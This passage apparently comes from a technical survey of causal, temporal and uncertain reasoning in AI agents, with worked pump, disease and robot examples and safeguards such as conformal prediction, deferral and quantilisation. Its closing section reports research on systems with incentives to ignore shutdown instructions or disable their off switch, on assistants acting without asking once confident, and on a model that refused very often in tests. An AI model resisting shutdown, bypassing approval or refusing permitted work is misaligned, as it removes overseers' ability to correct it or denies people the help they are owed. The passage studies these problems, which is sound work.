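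Their remedy starts by separating the data by source, or environment. Suppose the pictures come from two countries, with equal numbers of cows and camels in each, and the background matches the animal in 80% of pictures from the first country and 90% from the second. The network can identify the animal from its shape 75% of the time in both. Ordinary training mixes the pictures and favours the background, which is right 85% of the time. But grass means an 80% chance of a cow in one country and 90% in the other, while the shape means the same in both. In a third country where the background matches the animal in only 10% of pictures, a network that relies on background would be right 10% of the time, and one that relies on shape would still be right 75%.

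Invariant risk minimisation looks for features that predict well and for which a single classifier is the best possible in every environment. This is hard to calculate, so the practical version minimises

Σ [ error + λ × slope² ], summed over the training environments

The slope measures how fast the error in an environment would change if the classifier's output were scaled up or down slightly. If it isn't zero, a different classifier would do better in that environment. λ sets how much a nonzero slope counts against the features.

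The method has serious problems. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) proved, for a simple model of such data, that in the linear case the method needs more training environments than there are unstable features. With ten features like the background, it would need at least eleven countries, even with unlimited pictures from each. With fewer countries, the method relies on unstable features, and a classifier that uses only those features can have a lower training error than the correct one.

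More flexible networks can fail in a way that is harder to notice. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that a network can look almost perfectly invariant in training but act like an ordinarily trained one in environments that differ enough from the training ones. If the misleading correlations reverse in those environments, its accuracy can fall almost to zero.

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, showed that the practical version of invariant risk minimization can miss even simple invariances and do worse than ordinary training. They also found it extremely sensitive to which examples are in the sample. According to *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, by Guo, Zhang and colleagues, the method works on a standard test with coloured digits but can get much worse when the misleading correlation is strong,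 which is when it would be most useful. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) compared ordinary training, under the same conditions, with eight methods designed for new environments, and none of the eight did better overall.

Researchers still build on invariant risk minimisation. *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (Cheng et al., 2026) applies a related method to training language models to reason, and notes that the earlier methods were designed mainly for classifying images and tables. Language models also learn from text that mostly isn't sorted into environments. For these reasons, invariant risk minimisation is now more important as an idea than as a method engineers can rely on.

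### Learning by watching and learning by acting

Different environments are informative because something has intervened to make them different. A system can learn from interventions by people or events, or it can make its own.

The records of vibrating pumps in the section on causation fit equally well whether vibration causes bearing wear or wear causes vibration, so a Bayesian learner that starts at even odds will still be at even odds after reading a million records. An intervention such as damping pumps from the start can distinguish the two explanations, because it would leave 20% of bearings worn if vibration causes wear and 50% if wear causes vibration.

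Now suppose the learner damps 20 randomly chosen new pumps, and 4 of their bearings wear out. Each intact bearing multiplies the odds that vibration causes wear by 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6, and each worn one multiplies them by 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. The odds become 1.6¹⁶ × 0.4⁴ ≈ 47 to 1, a probability of about 98%.

Records of someone else's random trial would have been just as good. But a learner that acts for itself can also choose what to test. In the flight task, a choice between flights that differ only in price shows how much the user cares about price. Qiu and colleagues found that Gemma learned to give such choices more weight, especially after Bayesian teaching, but it could not choose which flights the user saw. An assistant that could choose them could test whichever preference it was least sure of, although it might then have to offer flights that the user doesn't want.

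The imitation experiments by de Haan and colleagues are better evidence that acting helps, because trying out different policies or questioning the expert identified the real causes when demonstrations alone could not. The calibration results are only suggestive. Damani and colleagues trained one model to rate its own answers as they changed during training, and a second model on a fixed set of answers. The first did better on unfamiliar questions. One reason they propose is that its confidence ratings had to change as its ability improved. But the first model also analysed its uncertainty in writing and used the same network to answer and to judge, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning from its own behaviour.

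An agent also needs a reason to experiment. Suppose damping costs 1 per pump, a worn bearing costs 20, and the agent thinks there is only a 10% chance that vibration causes wear. If it does, damping saves 0.3 × 20 = 6 per pump on average. The expected saving is therefore 0.6, which is less than the cost, so an agent that considers one pump at a time will never try damping. An agent that plans for the next 1,000 pumps would expect to lose 8 by testing damping on 20 of them. But if the test shows that vibration does cause wear, damping the remaining pumps would save about 5,000 after the cost of damping. Even at a 10% chance, that makes the trial worthwhile, but only an agent whose training rewards long-term results would learn to run it.

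## Adding explicit models of cause, time and probability

Instead of training a network, where errors are hard to find, engineers can move part of the reasoning into something a person can read, such as a causal graph, a short program or a clock. Cyc's developers wrote such structures by hand. In many newer designs, a language model writes them from the text of the problem, and then either the model or ordinary software works out the answer.

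### From text to a causal graph

Alongside their NoisyCausal benchmark, Xu and Fu proposed a method for answering its questions. One question says that 10% of people catch a disease. Of those, 70% take medicine, as do 30% of everyone else. Within three days, 90% of people who take it recover, compared with 40% of those who don't. What share of people are still infected after three days? The method takes a language model through five steps:

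1. List the variables (infection, medicine and recovery) and the probabilities in the text.
2. Decide for each pair whether one influences the other, and in which direction. Infection influences whether people take medicine, and both influence recovery.
3. Check that the arrows don't form a loop and that they agree with the text, and repair the graph if necessary.
4. Set out the graph, the observed values and the numbers in separate blocks.
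5. Calculate the answer from those blocks: 0.10 × (0.70 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.60) = 2.5%.

The method scored 80.7% on clean questions, compared with 62.8% for GPT-4 alone and 73.4% for a prompt that guides the model through causal reasoning without this pipeline. On questions with a misleading assumption, the method scored 69.9% and GPT-4 scored 48.5%. Removing the graph lowered accuracy to 65.3%, and randomly rewiring it lowered accuracy further, to 60.9%.

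These gains may not last. The method scored 82.3% on CLadder, but current reasoning models score over 90% without it. Patterns in the wording of the questions may help them.

Most errors occur at the second step. On clean questions, GPT-4 found 83.5% of the true arrows, and 87.1% of the arrows it drew were right. On questions with some values hidden and a confounder added, these figures fell to 72.1% and 76.2%. If GPT-4 misses arrows independently, it would find every arrow in a five-arrow graph about 41% of the time (0.835⁵) on clean questions and 19% on the harder ones.

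To measure the damage, Xu and Fu gave the model correct graphs and then introduced one error at a time.

| Graph | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct | 85.0% |
| One arrow missing | 81.7% |
| One false arrow added | 76.8% |
| One arrow reversed | 73.2% |

The disease question shows how a reversed causal arrow leads to wrong predictions. Suppose the model's arrow runs from medicine to infection instead of from infection to medicine. The model still fits the data, because 34% of people take medicine and 20.6% of them are infected, compared with 4.5% of the rest, which gives 10% overall. But it will predict that if everyone took medicine, the infection rate would rise from 10% to 20.6%.

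Even with a correct graph, 15% of the answers were wrong. One reason may be that the language model does the final calculation itself, although ordinary software could do it exactly. Another is that a graph doesn't determine how to interpret the numbers, so two readers could agree on every arrow and still get different answers. In one of Xu and Fu's examples, 25% of students have tutoring and 80% of them pass an exam, while 50% pass without it. In addition, 40% of students have strong ability and always pass. The official answer for the overall pass rate is 74.5%, which applies the 80% and 50% only to students without strong ability. A literal reading gives 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 50% = 57.5%.

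### Assumptions written as code

A probabilistic program is code that makes random choices to imitate how some part of the world works. For the pump with a warning, the program picks at random whether the pump is about to fail and then whether the warning comes on, using the same probabilities as before. If the program is run many times and the runs without a warning are discarded, the pump is about to fail in about 10% of the remaining runs, the same answer that Bayes' rule gives.

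This method, called rejection sampling, works for almost any program but discards most of the runs. If the evidence has a probability of one in a million, one usable run takes a million attempts on average.

*From Word Models to World Models* (Wong, Grand and colleagues, 2023) proposed that language models should translate ordinary sentences into probabilistic programs. Background knowledge is written as code that generates a possible world on each run. The program keeps only the runs that match the observations, and answers a question by counting how often each answer occurs in them. In the paper's main example, Josh wins several tug-of-war matches and then loses to Gabe. The loss could mean that Gabe is very strong or that Josh was lazy that day, and the program estimates how probable each explanation is. If all the answers come from the same runs, they can't contradict each other, so the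 probabilities of a claim and its negation always add up to 100%.

A fixed program can't use a detail its author left out, such as an injury. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (Wong, Collins and colleagues, 2025) therefore has a language model write a new program for each situation. The model translates the observations and questions into code, describes the relevant background, lists which variables depend on which, and writes the full program. At most stages it produces several candidates and keeps the one it scores highest.

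The experiments used short stories about tug-of-war, canoe races and biathlons. People and the system judged the athletes' strength, effort or accuracy and predicted the result of the next match. In the last experiment, comments from other participants introduced new details such as injuries. The programs, written by Llama-3.1-70B, matched people's judgements better than Llama's own answers did, whether or not Llama reasoned step by step. The programs matched people about as well as one group of people matched another.

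That is good evidence that the programs capture how people reason about such stories, but people can be wrong too. The final check on each program was also weak. The system accepted the first program that ran and returned an answer, so one with a reversed causal arrow would pass.

In *RefineStat* (2025), a small language model rewrites a probabilistic program's starting probabilities or likelihoods when the program fails statistical reliability checks. *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) trains a language model to reproduce the probabilities that such programs calculate. This training could extend Bayesian teaching to problems for which nobody has written an ideal reasoner.

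### Bayes' rule against updates in words

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) found that programs that calculate exactly were at a disadvantage in forecasting, even though exact calculation should help an agent revise a probability as evidence arrives.

Murphy's agent searches the web in up to ten steps. After each step, it records a probability, the main evidence for and against, and the open questions. On about 400 past questions, keeping this record raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by 3.0 points and Gemini 3 Flash's by 2.0, but made no clear difference to GPT-5.4's. The score is 100 × (1 − √(average squared error)), so always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100.

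The agent's updates are in words, because the model simply states a new probability after reading the evidence. For comparison, Murphy replayed the same evidence for 80 questions and calculated the updates with Bayes' rule. Gemini 3 Flash rated from 0 to 10 how typical each search result would be if the event were going to happen, and separately if it weren't. With ratings r₁ and r₀,

new odds = old odds × [ (r₁ + 0.5) / (r₀ + 0.5) ]^α

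Ratings of 8 and 4 give a ratio of 8.5 / 4.5 ≈ 1.89. If α is 1, this ratio raises a forecast from 50% to 65%.

The exponent α is there because search results often repeat each other. Suppose five news articles all copy the same press release. Multiplying the odds by 1.89 five times raises the forecast to 96%, but the last four articles add nothing, so it should stay at 65%. The correct rule for two pieces of evidence is

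P(o₁, o₂ | s) = P(o₁ | s) × P(o₂ | s, o₁)

where s is either outcome. If the second article is a copy, its probability given the first is about 1 whichever outcome is true, so it leaves the odds unchanged. Using P(o₂ | s) instead counts the same evidence twice.

Setting α to 0.2 would correct exactly for five copies, but no single value of α works for both copies and independent articles. Five independent articles should raise the forecast to 96%, and with α at 0.2 they would raise it only to 65%.

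| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate (market price or 50%) | 63.1 |
| Bayes' rule, each result rated on its own | 63.1 |
| Bayes' rule, summaries rated in light of earlier evidence | 65.7 |
| Updates in words | 70.4 |

When the model rated each result on its own, the best α was 0.05, which reduces a ratio of 1.89 to 1.03, so the evidence has almost no effect. The best version of Bayes' rule used an α of 0.35. Bayes' rule still did worse, even though Murphy chose these values on the same 80 questions, which favours it.

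The problem is probably in the likelihoods rather than in Bayes' rule. The rating scale limits the ratio to 10.5 / 0.5 = 21, and setting α to 0.35 reduces this to 2.9. Even an official announcement that settles a question could therefore raise a 50% forecast only to 74%. Reasoning in words has no such limit, and it also lets the model reinterpret old evidence. In one run, the agent was forecasting whether the website WorldAtlas would show the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. It held its forecast at 65% for several steps, then lowered it to 28% at the end without a new search, after realising that the site's maps were fixed images that someone would have to edit. The name didn't appear in time.

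### Clocks and expiry dates

Time is easier to represent explicitly because a clock provides the number. An agent can get the time as text in its prompt, but that text may be missing, buried in a long conversation or altered by an attacker. In *ChronoState*, Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) instead fed elapsed time directly into the internal activity of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B. They converted the number of seconds into 31 values, using waves at 15 time scales and a logarithm, and trained small added parts of the network to use them. The model then chose actions such as reusing stored data or fetching it again.

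| How the model learned the time | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| In the prompt, without training | 37% |
| Not at all, with training | 55% |
| As a separate input, with training | 93% |
| In the prompt, with training | 99% |

The untrained model did no better with the time in the prompt than without it, so training mattered more than how the model received the time. The model trained with the separate input also did not learn a general rule. It scored only 51% on questions that were only about when a usage limit resets, because its training had covered resets only in combination with other rules. When it received the wrong time, its choices usually matched that time, so the clock has to be reliable.

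For simple cases, Siavoshian and colleagues recommend ordinary code, which can check whether a piece of information has passed its expiry date. In the standby pump example from the section on time, a note about the pump should expire after about 2.6 days, when a new inspection becomes worthwhile.

This only works if each note in the agent's memory includes the inspection date. If the agent copies the note into a summary and gives it the date of copying, an old inspection will look new.

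The expiry date also depends on the assumed rate of change. If the designer assumes the pump has a 1% chance of changing state each day, when the true figure is 10%, the note will last 29 days instead of 2.6. An expiry date doesn't account for unexpected events either. If a flood reaches the pump an hour after the inspection, the agent has to recognise that the note is out of date even though it hasn't expired.

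### Robots that plan with causal models

Robots can test their causal models by acting, and they often have physical laws to build on. *A Causal Bayesian Network and Probabilistic Programming Based Reasoning Framework* (Cannizzaro, Groom and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated robot that stacks blocks. Before placing a block, the robot runs a physics simulation of many possible towers, with random errors in where it sees the blocks and where its hand will put the next one. It then aims for the middle of the area in which the tower is most likely to stand. The model was right about 88.6% of 1,000 test towers, and the robot completed 94.2% of its tasks. Its designers measured the size of the errors beforehand and explicitly assumed that they follow a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction. *Causal Artificial Intelligence for Robust Robot Reasoning under Uncertainty*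 (Cannizzaro, 2025) also covers planning with confounders that the robot can't observe.

In *A Practical Causal Framework for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Castri, Beraldo and Bellotto (2026) tested a causal model on a real robot among people. In simulation, their system learned a causal graph in which time and place influence how crowded an area is, crowds and obstacles slow the robot down, and speed affects battery use. In the real building, they kept the graph and updated only its probabilities, using two minutes of data for each of two settings. The robot then looked for the route that minimized a combined measure of distance, crowding and battery use.

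The causal planner reached all 10 points on its route in one setting and all 9 in the other. A standard planner that took the shortest path ran into the crowd and stopped after 3 of 9 points and 2 of 6. The causal planner's routes were longer, at 37 and 31 metres, compared with planned routes of 21 and 19 metres.

The result shows that predicting crowds helps, but it is weak evidence that causal reasoning helps. The robot predicted crowds from time and place alone. Nothing in the graph influences the time of day, so setting the time in the model gives the same prediction as observing it. With an ordinary forecast from the same data, the robot would presumably have chosen the same detours.

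Causal reasoning changes the battery estimate. Obstacles slow the robot and make it use more power, so records of fast trips come mostly from clear routes. Suppose a trip at top speed uses 10 units of battery without obstacles and 16 with them. If 30% of all trips meet obstacles but only 5% of the fast ones do, averaging the records of fast trips gives 10.3 units. The adjustment formula uses the 30% rate instead and gives 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 16 = 11.8. In simulation, the adjusted estimates were more accurate at every obstacle level that Castri and colleagues tried. The real trips were too short to test this.

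A causal model can also help after a plan fails. In *Interventional Causal Circuits for Safe Robot Action Testing and Failure Recovery* (Vasantakumaar, Schierenbeck and Beetz, 2026), a simulated robot carries milk from a counter to a table. If a safety test rejects its plan, the system identifies the setting most likely to be at fault, such as where the robot stands, and changes it. Over 5,000 tasks, this reduced failed attempts from 97 to 87 with a good planner, and from 4,280 to 2,674 with one the researchers had deliberately made worse. The diagnosis is crude, because the system chooses the setting least typical of past successes, which isn't always the one that caused the failure.

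### Where the assumptions come from

In all these designs, the explicit model's conclusions are reliable only if its assumptions are right, so the brittleness may simply move into the choice of variables, causal arrows or likelihoods. A program that leaves electrical faults off its list of causes will never diagnose one, even if it applies Bayes' rule exactly. If a language model writes the list, odd wording that could have changed its direct answer may instead change which causes it includes.

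Wong and colleagues avoid the limits of a fixed list by having the language model write a new model for each situation. This relies on the language model to identify what matters, which models often fail to do. Statistical checks like those in *RefineStat* can reject some bad programs. However, as in the vibrating pumps example, a program that reverses cause and effect can fit the records as well as the correct one, in which case no check against those records alone can tell the two apart.

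A system can also detect when a case falls outside its training data. The model used by Vasantakumaar and colleagues assigns a probability of exactly zero to combinations of settings that did not appear in training. If every setting of a failed plan lies outside the range covered in training, the system offers no correction. This works for the settings the system measures, but the system would not detect that the milk carton is wet unless that was recorded.

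Unexpected results can reveal such omissions. Eberding and Thórisson, in *Causal reasoning over probabilistic uncertainty*, describe AERA, a system that plans by chaining together small causal models it has learned. Each model also predicts how uncertain its result will be, and the uncertainty grows along the chain. If each of nine steps adds an independent error of 1 cm, the typical error at the end is √9 = 3 cm. If that error is too large for the goal, AERA plans smaller movements with more observations between them. When a result falls well outside the predicted range, it treats its causal model as faulty and looks for a better one. Eberding and Thórisson state that the method assumes that relationships are linear, errors follow a normal distribution, and the system can measure every relevant variable. AERA also discovers a mistake only after acting on it, which is too late if the action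 has already flooded a basement.

An explicit model at least gives people a chance to find the mistake earlier. A doctor would quickly notice an arrow from medicine to infection, while the same error inside a neural network might show up only in its decisions. But an agent that writes a new model for every decision may produce far more models than people can check. Software can do some of the checking by having the agent build the graph from several wordings of the same text and sending people only the cases where the arrows differ. This check would still miss an arrow that the agent gets wrong every time.

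## Safeguards at the moment of decision

Some safeguards are meant to limit the damage when a mistake, such as confusing cause and effect, gets past every check. An agent can give a set of possible answers instead of one, hand a case to a person, check for new information before it acts, ask whether an action is wanted, or avoid extreme actions.

### Sets of answers

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, turns a model's scores into a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the most common version. For an agent that diagnoses pumps, it works like this:

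1. Collect n past breakdowns with known causes that the model did not see in training. Give each a score of 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true cause, so a high score means a bad miss.
2. Choose an acceptable error rate α and sort the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.
3. For a new breakdown, keep every cause whose score is no higher than the threshold.

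Suppose there are 19 past breakdowns and α is 10%. The threshold is then the 18th-lowest score, since 20 × 0.9 = 18. If that score is 0.75, the agent keeps every cause with a probability of at least 25%. If it assigns a pump failure probabilities of 60% for a worn bearing, 30% for a leaking seal and 10% for a blocked inlet, the set contains the bearing and the seal.

The guarantee comes from counting. If the new breakdown resembles the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 positions when all 20 scores are ranked. It therefore has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the lowest 18, in which case the set contains the true cause. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor or its probabilities are badly calibrated, but a poor model's sets may be too large to be useful.

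The 90% coverage is an average over all cases, so it could be 98% on the easier three-quarters of breakdowns and 66% on the rest. An agent that acts only when the set contains a single cause may also be right less than 90% of the time when it acts. If 50 of 100 sets contain one cause and all ten misses fall among them, the agent is right in 40 of those 50 cases, or 80%.

The counting argument requires exchangeability, meaning that past and future cases could be swapped without changing their statistics. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) calls exchangeability the method's fundamental requirement.

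Exchangeability can fail even when the questions stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight small language models with a coverage target of 90%. They varied the temperature, which makes a model's probabilities more or less extreme, and how precisely the computer stores the model's numbers. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, coverage under one combination of settings was 90.2% when the threshold came from the same combination, but averaged 63.9% and fell as low as 50.8% when the threshold came from a different one.

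In the pump example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 100%, so 60%, 30% and 10% become 78%, 20% and 2%. The old cut-off of 25% now excludes the leaking seal, even though the agent has no new evidence about the pump. The effect varied between models and benchmarks, and coverage was sometimes too high instead. An operator who knows all the possible settings can calculate a cut-off for each and use the most inclusive one, which restores the guarantee but makes the sets larger.

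If the mix of cases changes, operators can give more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) shows that this preserves the guarantee when the change is known. If obscure faults made up 20% of past breakdowns and will make up 60% of future ones, each past obscure fault counts three times and every other case counts half. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (2022), Barber, Candès and colleagues give recent cases more weight, which reduces the loss of coverage when conditions drift. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025), Lin, Li and colleagues weight past questions by their similarity to the new prompt. None of these methods can give weight to a kind of fault missing from past cases.

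### When to hand a case over

A set with two causes in it doesn't tell the agent what to do. It can abstain, or defer by handing the case to a person or another system. Let p be the probability that the agent's own choice is right, E the cost of an error and R the cost of a referral. Acting costs (1 − p) × E on average. Referring costs R if the reviewer is always right, so the agent should act only if

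p > 1 − R / E

If an error carries a loss of E = 100 and a referral to a reviewer carries a loss of R = 5, the confidence threshold for acting without referral is 95%. If the reviewer is wrong with probability h, the expected loss from a referral is R + h × E, and the threshold falls to 1 − R / E − h. A reviewer who is wrong 3% of the time lowers it to 92%.

This rule works badly when the agent's confidence is poorly calibrated. Suppose the reviewer is always right. If the agent reports 96% confidence in cases where it is right only 80% of the time, it acts at an average cost of 20, when a referral would have cost 5. If it reports 90% confidence in cases where it is right 99% of the time, it refers them at a cost of 5 each, when acting would have cost 1 on average. With these costs, overconfidence can waste up to 95 per case, while underconfidence can waste at most 5.

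An operator can instead use past cases to find the stated confidence at which the agent is right 95% of the time. But Moon's experiments showed that this correction may not carry over to different questions.

An agent needs to weigh these costs rather than rely on general caution. If it refers every case, it incurs a cost of 5 each time, even when it is rightly 99.9% sure and acting would cost only 0.1 on average. Mikaelson and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5.5 refused very often in their tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol treated scenarios as plain arithmetic, even those that included legal constraints. They suggest that leading models may be moving towards one extreme or the other.

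### Rechecking before acting

An agent's correct decision can become wrong before the agent acts on it. *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks at 13:05 for somewhere to have dinner at 20:30. The assistant chooses the best-rated restaurant nearby. At 18:40, the grid operator announces that a substation will shut down at 19:50. The substation supplies the restaurant's district, but the announcement mentions neither the restaurant nor the district.

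If a fact changes at a constant rate λ, the probability that it still holds when the agent acts is

e^(−λ × age of the evidence at the decision) × e^(−λ × time from decision to action)

Fresher evidence at the moment of decision only improves the chance that a fact is true then, not the chance that it stays true until the system acts. If a fact changes at a rate of 0.1 per day, and is certain at the decision, it has a 74% chance of still holding three days later. If a plan depends on four such facts, which change independently, the chance that all four still hold is only 30%. If a second check two hours before acting confirms one of these facts, its chance of holding rises to 99%.

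The harder part is finding the relevant news. Merimi and colleagues' system keeps a ledger of open decisions, with the evidence, deadlines and background facts for each. It sends every news item to the three decisions that match it best. In one version, a model also writes, at the time of the decision, "watch conditions" describing events that would spoil the plan. At the last chance to change the plan, the model reads the news it has received and either keeps its choice or switches.

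The hardest test of finding relevant news used 128 invented decisions about dinners, train journeys, hikes and shop pickups. In half of them, a later notice made the original choice wrong. Some of these notices named the choice itself or something it was known to depend on, while others used an unfamiliar name or mentioned only a more distant dependency, such as a substation. In the other half, related news should have made no difference, for example because a power cut would end before dinner.

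| News the model received | Decisive notices delivered | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3-235B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Items matching the decision's text | 62% | 78.9% | 60.2% | 55.5% |
| Items matching the text or any background fact | 100% | 93.0% | 61.7% | 54.7% |
| Items matching the text or the watch conditions | 92% | 91.4% | 64.1% | 61.7% |
| Everything published | 100% | 91.4% | 56.2% | 56.2% |
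| Exactly the related news | 100% | 99.2% | 70.3% | 59.4% |

When a decisive notice arrived, the models switched plans at least 90% of the time, so Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy depended mainly on whether it received the notice. The other two models switched too readily. Even when they received exactly the related news, both abandoned every plan for which the disruption would end before the activity began, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept all of those plans. Watch conditions therefore worked best for the weaker models, because these conditions delivered only 20 of 96 distracting notices, while matching every background fact delivered 89.

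GPT-6.1 Sol scored 98.7% on another set of 75 decisions, whose decisive notices were easier to match. Code that discarded any change starting after the activity raised Qwen3-235B's score there from 85.3% to 92.0%, but with only 75 decisions, that gain could be due to chance. Real news is also longer and vaguer than these notices. The ledger accepts every report without checking it, so a false report of a power cut could make an agent cancel a good plan.

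### Asking what people want

Rechecking the facts doesn't help an agent that has the wrong objective, like the pump agent that ignored the flooded basement. One proposed remedy is to make the system unsure of its objective, so that it has a reason to ask.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse a robot that tries to do what a person wants without knowing exactly what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and give the person a chance to switch it off. Let U be the action's value to the person, with 0 for being switched off. A rational person allows the action only if U is not negative, so the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

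Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

where E means the average under the robot's beliefs. This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) works through an example from Stuart Russell in which an assistant considers booking an expensive hotel. If the assistant thinks the booking's value is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60, booking is worth 10 on average. Asking first is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, because the user has a 60% chance of approving and an approved booking is worth 30 on average. If the range is −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and asking first is worth 40.5, so an assistant that is more confident the booking is good has little reason to ask.

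A small amount of human error can then remove the confident assistant's reason to ask. If the user gives the wrong answer with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε to that assistant. Once ε exceeds about 1.2%, it does better by booking without asking. For the less confident assistant, the limit is about 31%. Ignoring a person is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which shouldn't offer its off switch to a toddler travelling alone.

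A system that is confidently wrong may ignore an instruction to shut down. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) analyses a game in which a programming error gives the system a faulty reward function 10% of the time. In half of those cases, the system ignores the instruction and takes an action that lowers the person's utility by 50, because continuing looks better under its faulty function whatever the person wants. Averaged over all games, these cases lower the person's utility by 2.5, while the most the person can gain in any other case is 2. When Carey hard-coded the system to obey the instruction, the person could gain 0.9 on average. But a faulty system still avoided the off switch when it could.

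*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that a system can have an incentive to disable its off switch even when the person overseeing it is perfectly rational, if the system and the person each see only part of the situation.

A system may also lose its incentive to defer once it has learned all it can from observing people and has no uncertainty left. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. Defenders reply that a system with correct beliefs about what people want would resist shutdown only when shutdown would be bad for those people. On this view, the real danger is a system whose starting assumptions rule out people's true preferences, and designers can reduce that danger by starting with a wide range of possible objectives and keeping some uncertainty.

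This reply works in principle, but it moves the difficulty to choosing the system's starting assumptions. Neth argues that the approach was attractive because designers didn't have to specify people's preferences correctly, but that choosing the right starting beliefs about those preferences may be just as hard. An objective that starts with a probability of zero will stay at zero, just as an agent can't diagnose an electrical fault that is missing from its list of causes. Making the system as uncertain as possible doesn't solve this, because a system that is less sure than its evidence warrants produces less value.

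Inverse reward design gives a system more specific reasons for doubt. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the reward function a designer writes as evidence of what the designer wants, rather than as a definition of it. In their example, a designer expects a robot to meet only grass and dirt, and rewards it for reaching a target quickly while avoiding grass. The robot later encounters lava, which the designer had not considered. The method assumes that

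P(written reward | true reward) is proportional to exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in the expected setting)

where β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The expected setting has no lava, so the written reward would be equally likely whether the designer hates lava or doesn't mind it. Bayes' rule therefore leaves the robot unsure about lava.

The robot also has to plan cautiously, because if it averages over the possibilities, its uncertainty may not affect its choice. Suppose a five-step route crosses lava, a detour takes nine steps, and each step subtracts 1 from the robot's score. If crossing the lava could add anything from −10 to 10, the short route scores −5 on average, which beats the detour's −9. In the worst case, the short route scores −15, so a robot that plans for the worst takes the detour.

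In simulations, this approach greatly reduced how often robots entered lava, even when nobody had given them a way to recognise it. It worked less well when the robot first had to classify everything it saw as a familiar type of terrain. A robot that plans for the worst will also avoid good surprises, such as a pot of gold, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be important. The same reasoning could help the pump agent. If its designers had only dry sites in mind when they set the cost of a failure, that figure is weak evidence of the cost above a basement, so the agent should ask them about it.

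### Choosing among ordinary actions

Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, doesn't require the system to doubt its objective. The designer chooses a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those people usually take, and a fraction q. The system ranks these actions by estimated utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. No action can then be more than 1/q times as likely as it was among ordinary actions, so

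expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of an ordinary action

This holds for any kind of harm, including kinds the designer never thought of.

Quantilisation also limits the damage from the optimiser's curse. In the earlier example, one maintenance schedule in 1,000 switched off the failure alarm, and a search through 5,000 schedules had a 99% chance of choosing such a schedule. Setting q = 10% reduces that chance to 0.001 / 0.1 = 1%. But the limit applies to each decision separately, so over 100 independent decisions the chance of choosing such a schedule at least once is 63%.

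A system that chooses at random from the top 10% of actions, ranked by estimated value, will usually miss the best ones. If true values and estimation errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the action it chooses has an average true value of about 1.2, compared with 2.3 for the best-looking of 1,000. The ordinary actions it draws from must also be safe enough. If 5% of them are disastrous but look excellent, they make up half of the top 10%, so the system will choose a disastrous one half the time.

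### Which errors each safeguard catches

| Safeguard | Causation | Time | Uncertainty | Utility | Missed opportunities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal prediction | No | No | Yes, if new cases resemble old ones | No | Cases left undecided |
| Deferral | Only if the agent is unsure | Only if the agent is unsure | Yes, if confidence is calibrated | No, if the wrong costs set the threshold | Referrals of cases the agent had right |
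| Rechecking | No | Yes, if the news arrives | No | No | Good plans dropped over irrelevant news |
| Off-switch game | If the person notices | If the person notices | If the person notices | Yes, while the system stays unsure | Delays while waiting for approval |
| Inverse reward design | No | No | No | Yes, in situations the designer overlooked | Good surprises avoided |
| Quantilisation | Limits harm | Limits harm | Limits harm | Limits harm | The best actions |

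Causal errors are especially hard to catch. In the pneumonia records, conformal prediction could give reliable sets of outcomes for asthma patients as long as hospitals kept sending them to intensive care. Sending them home would change their treatment and break the exchangeability that conformal prediction assumes. A doctor reviewing the case would probably notice the danger, but an agent that defers only when unsure might never refer the case to a doctor.

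Deferral and the off-switch game both depend on the agent's own uncertainty, so they can fail together when the agent is confidently wrong. Combining them may therefore add little protection, as with votes among similar systems. A fixed rule, such as requiring approval for any irreversible action, doesn't depend on the agent's confidence. Like Carey's hard-coded shutdown, it works only if the agent can't get around it. It also requires approval even when the agent is right.
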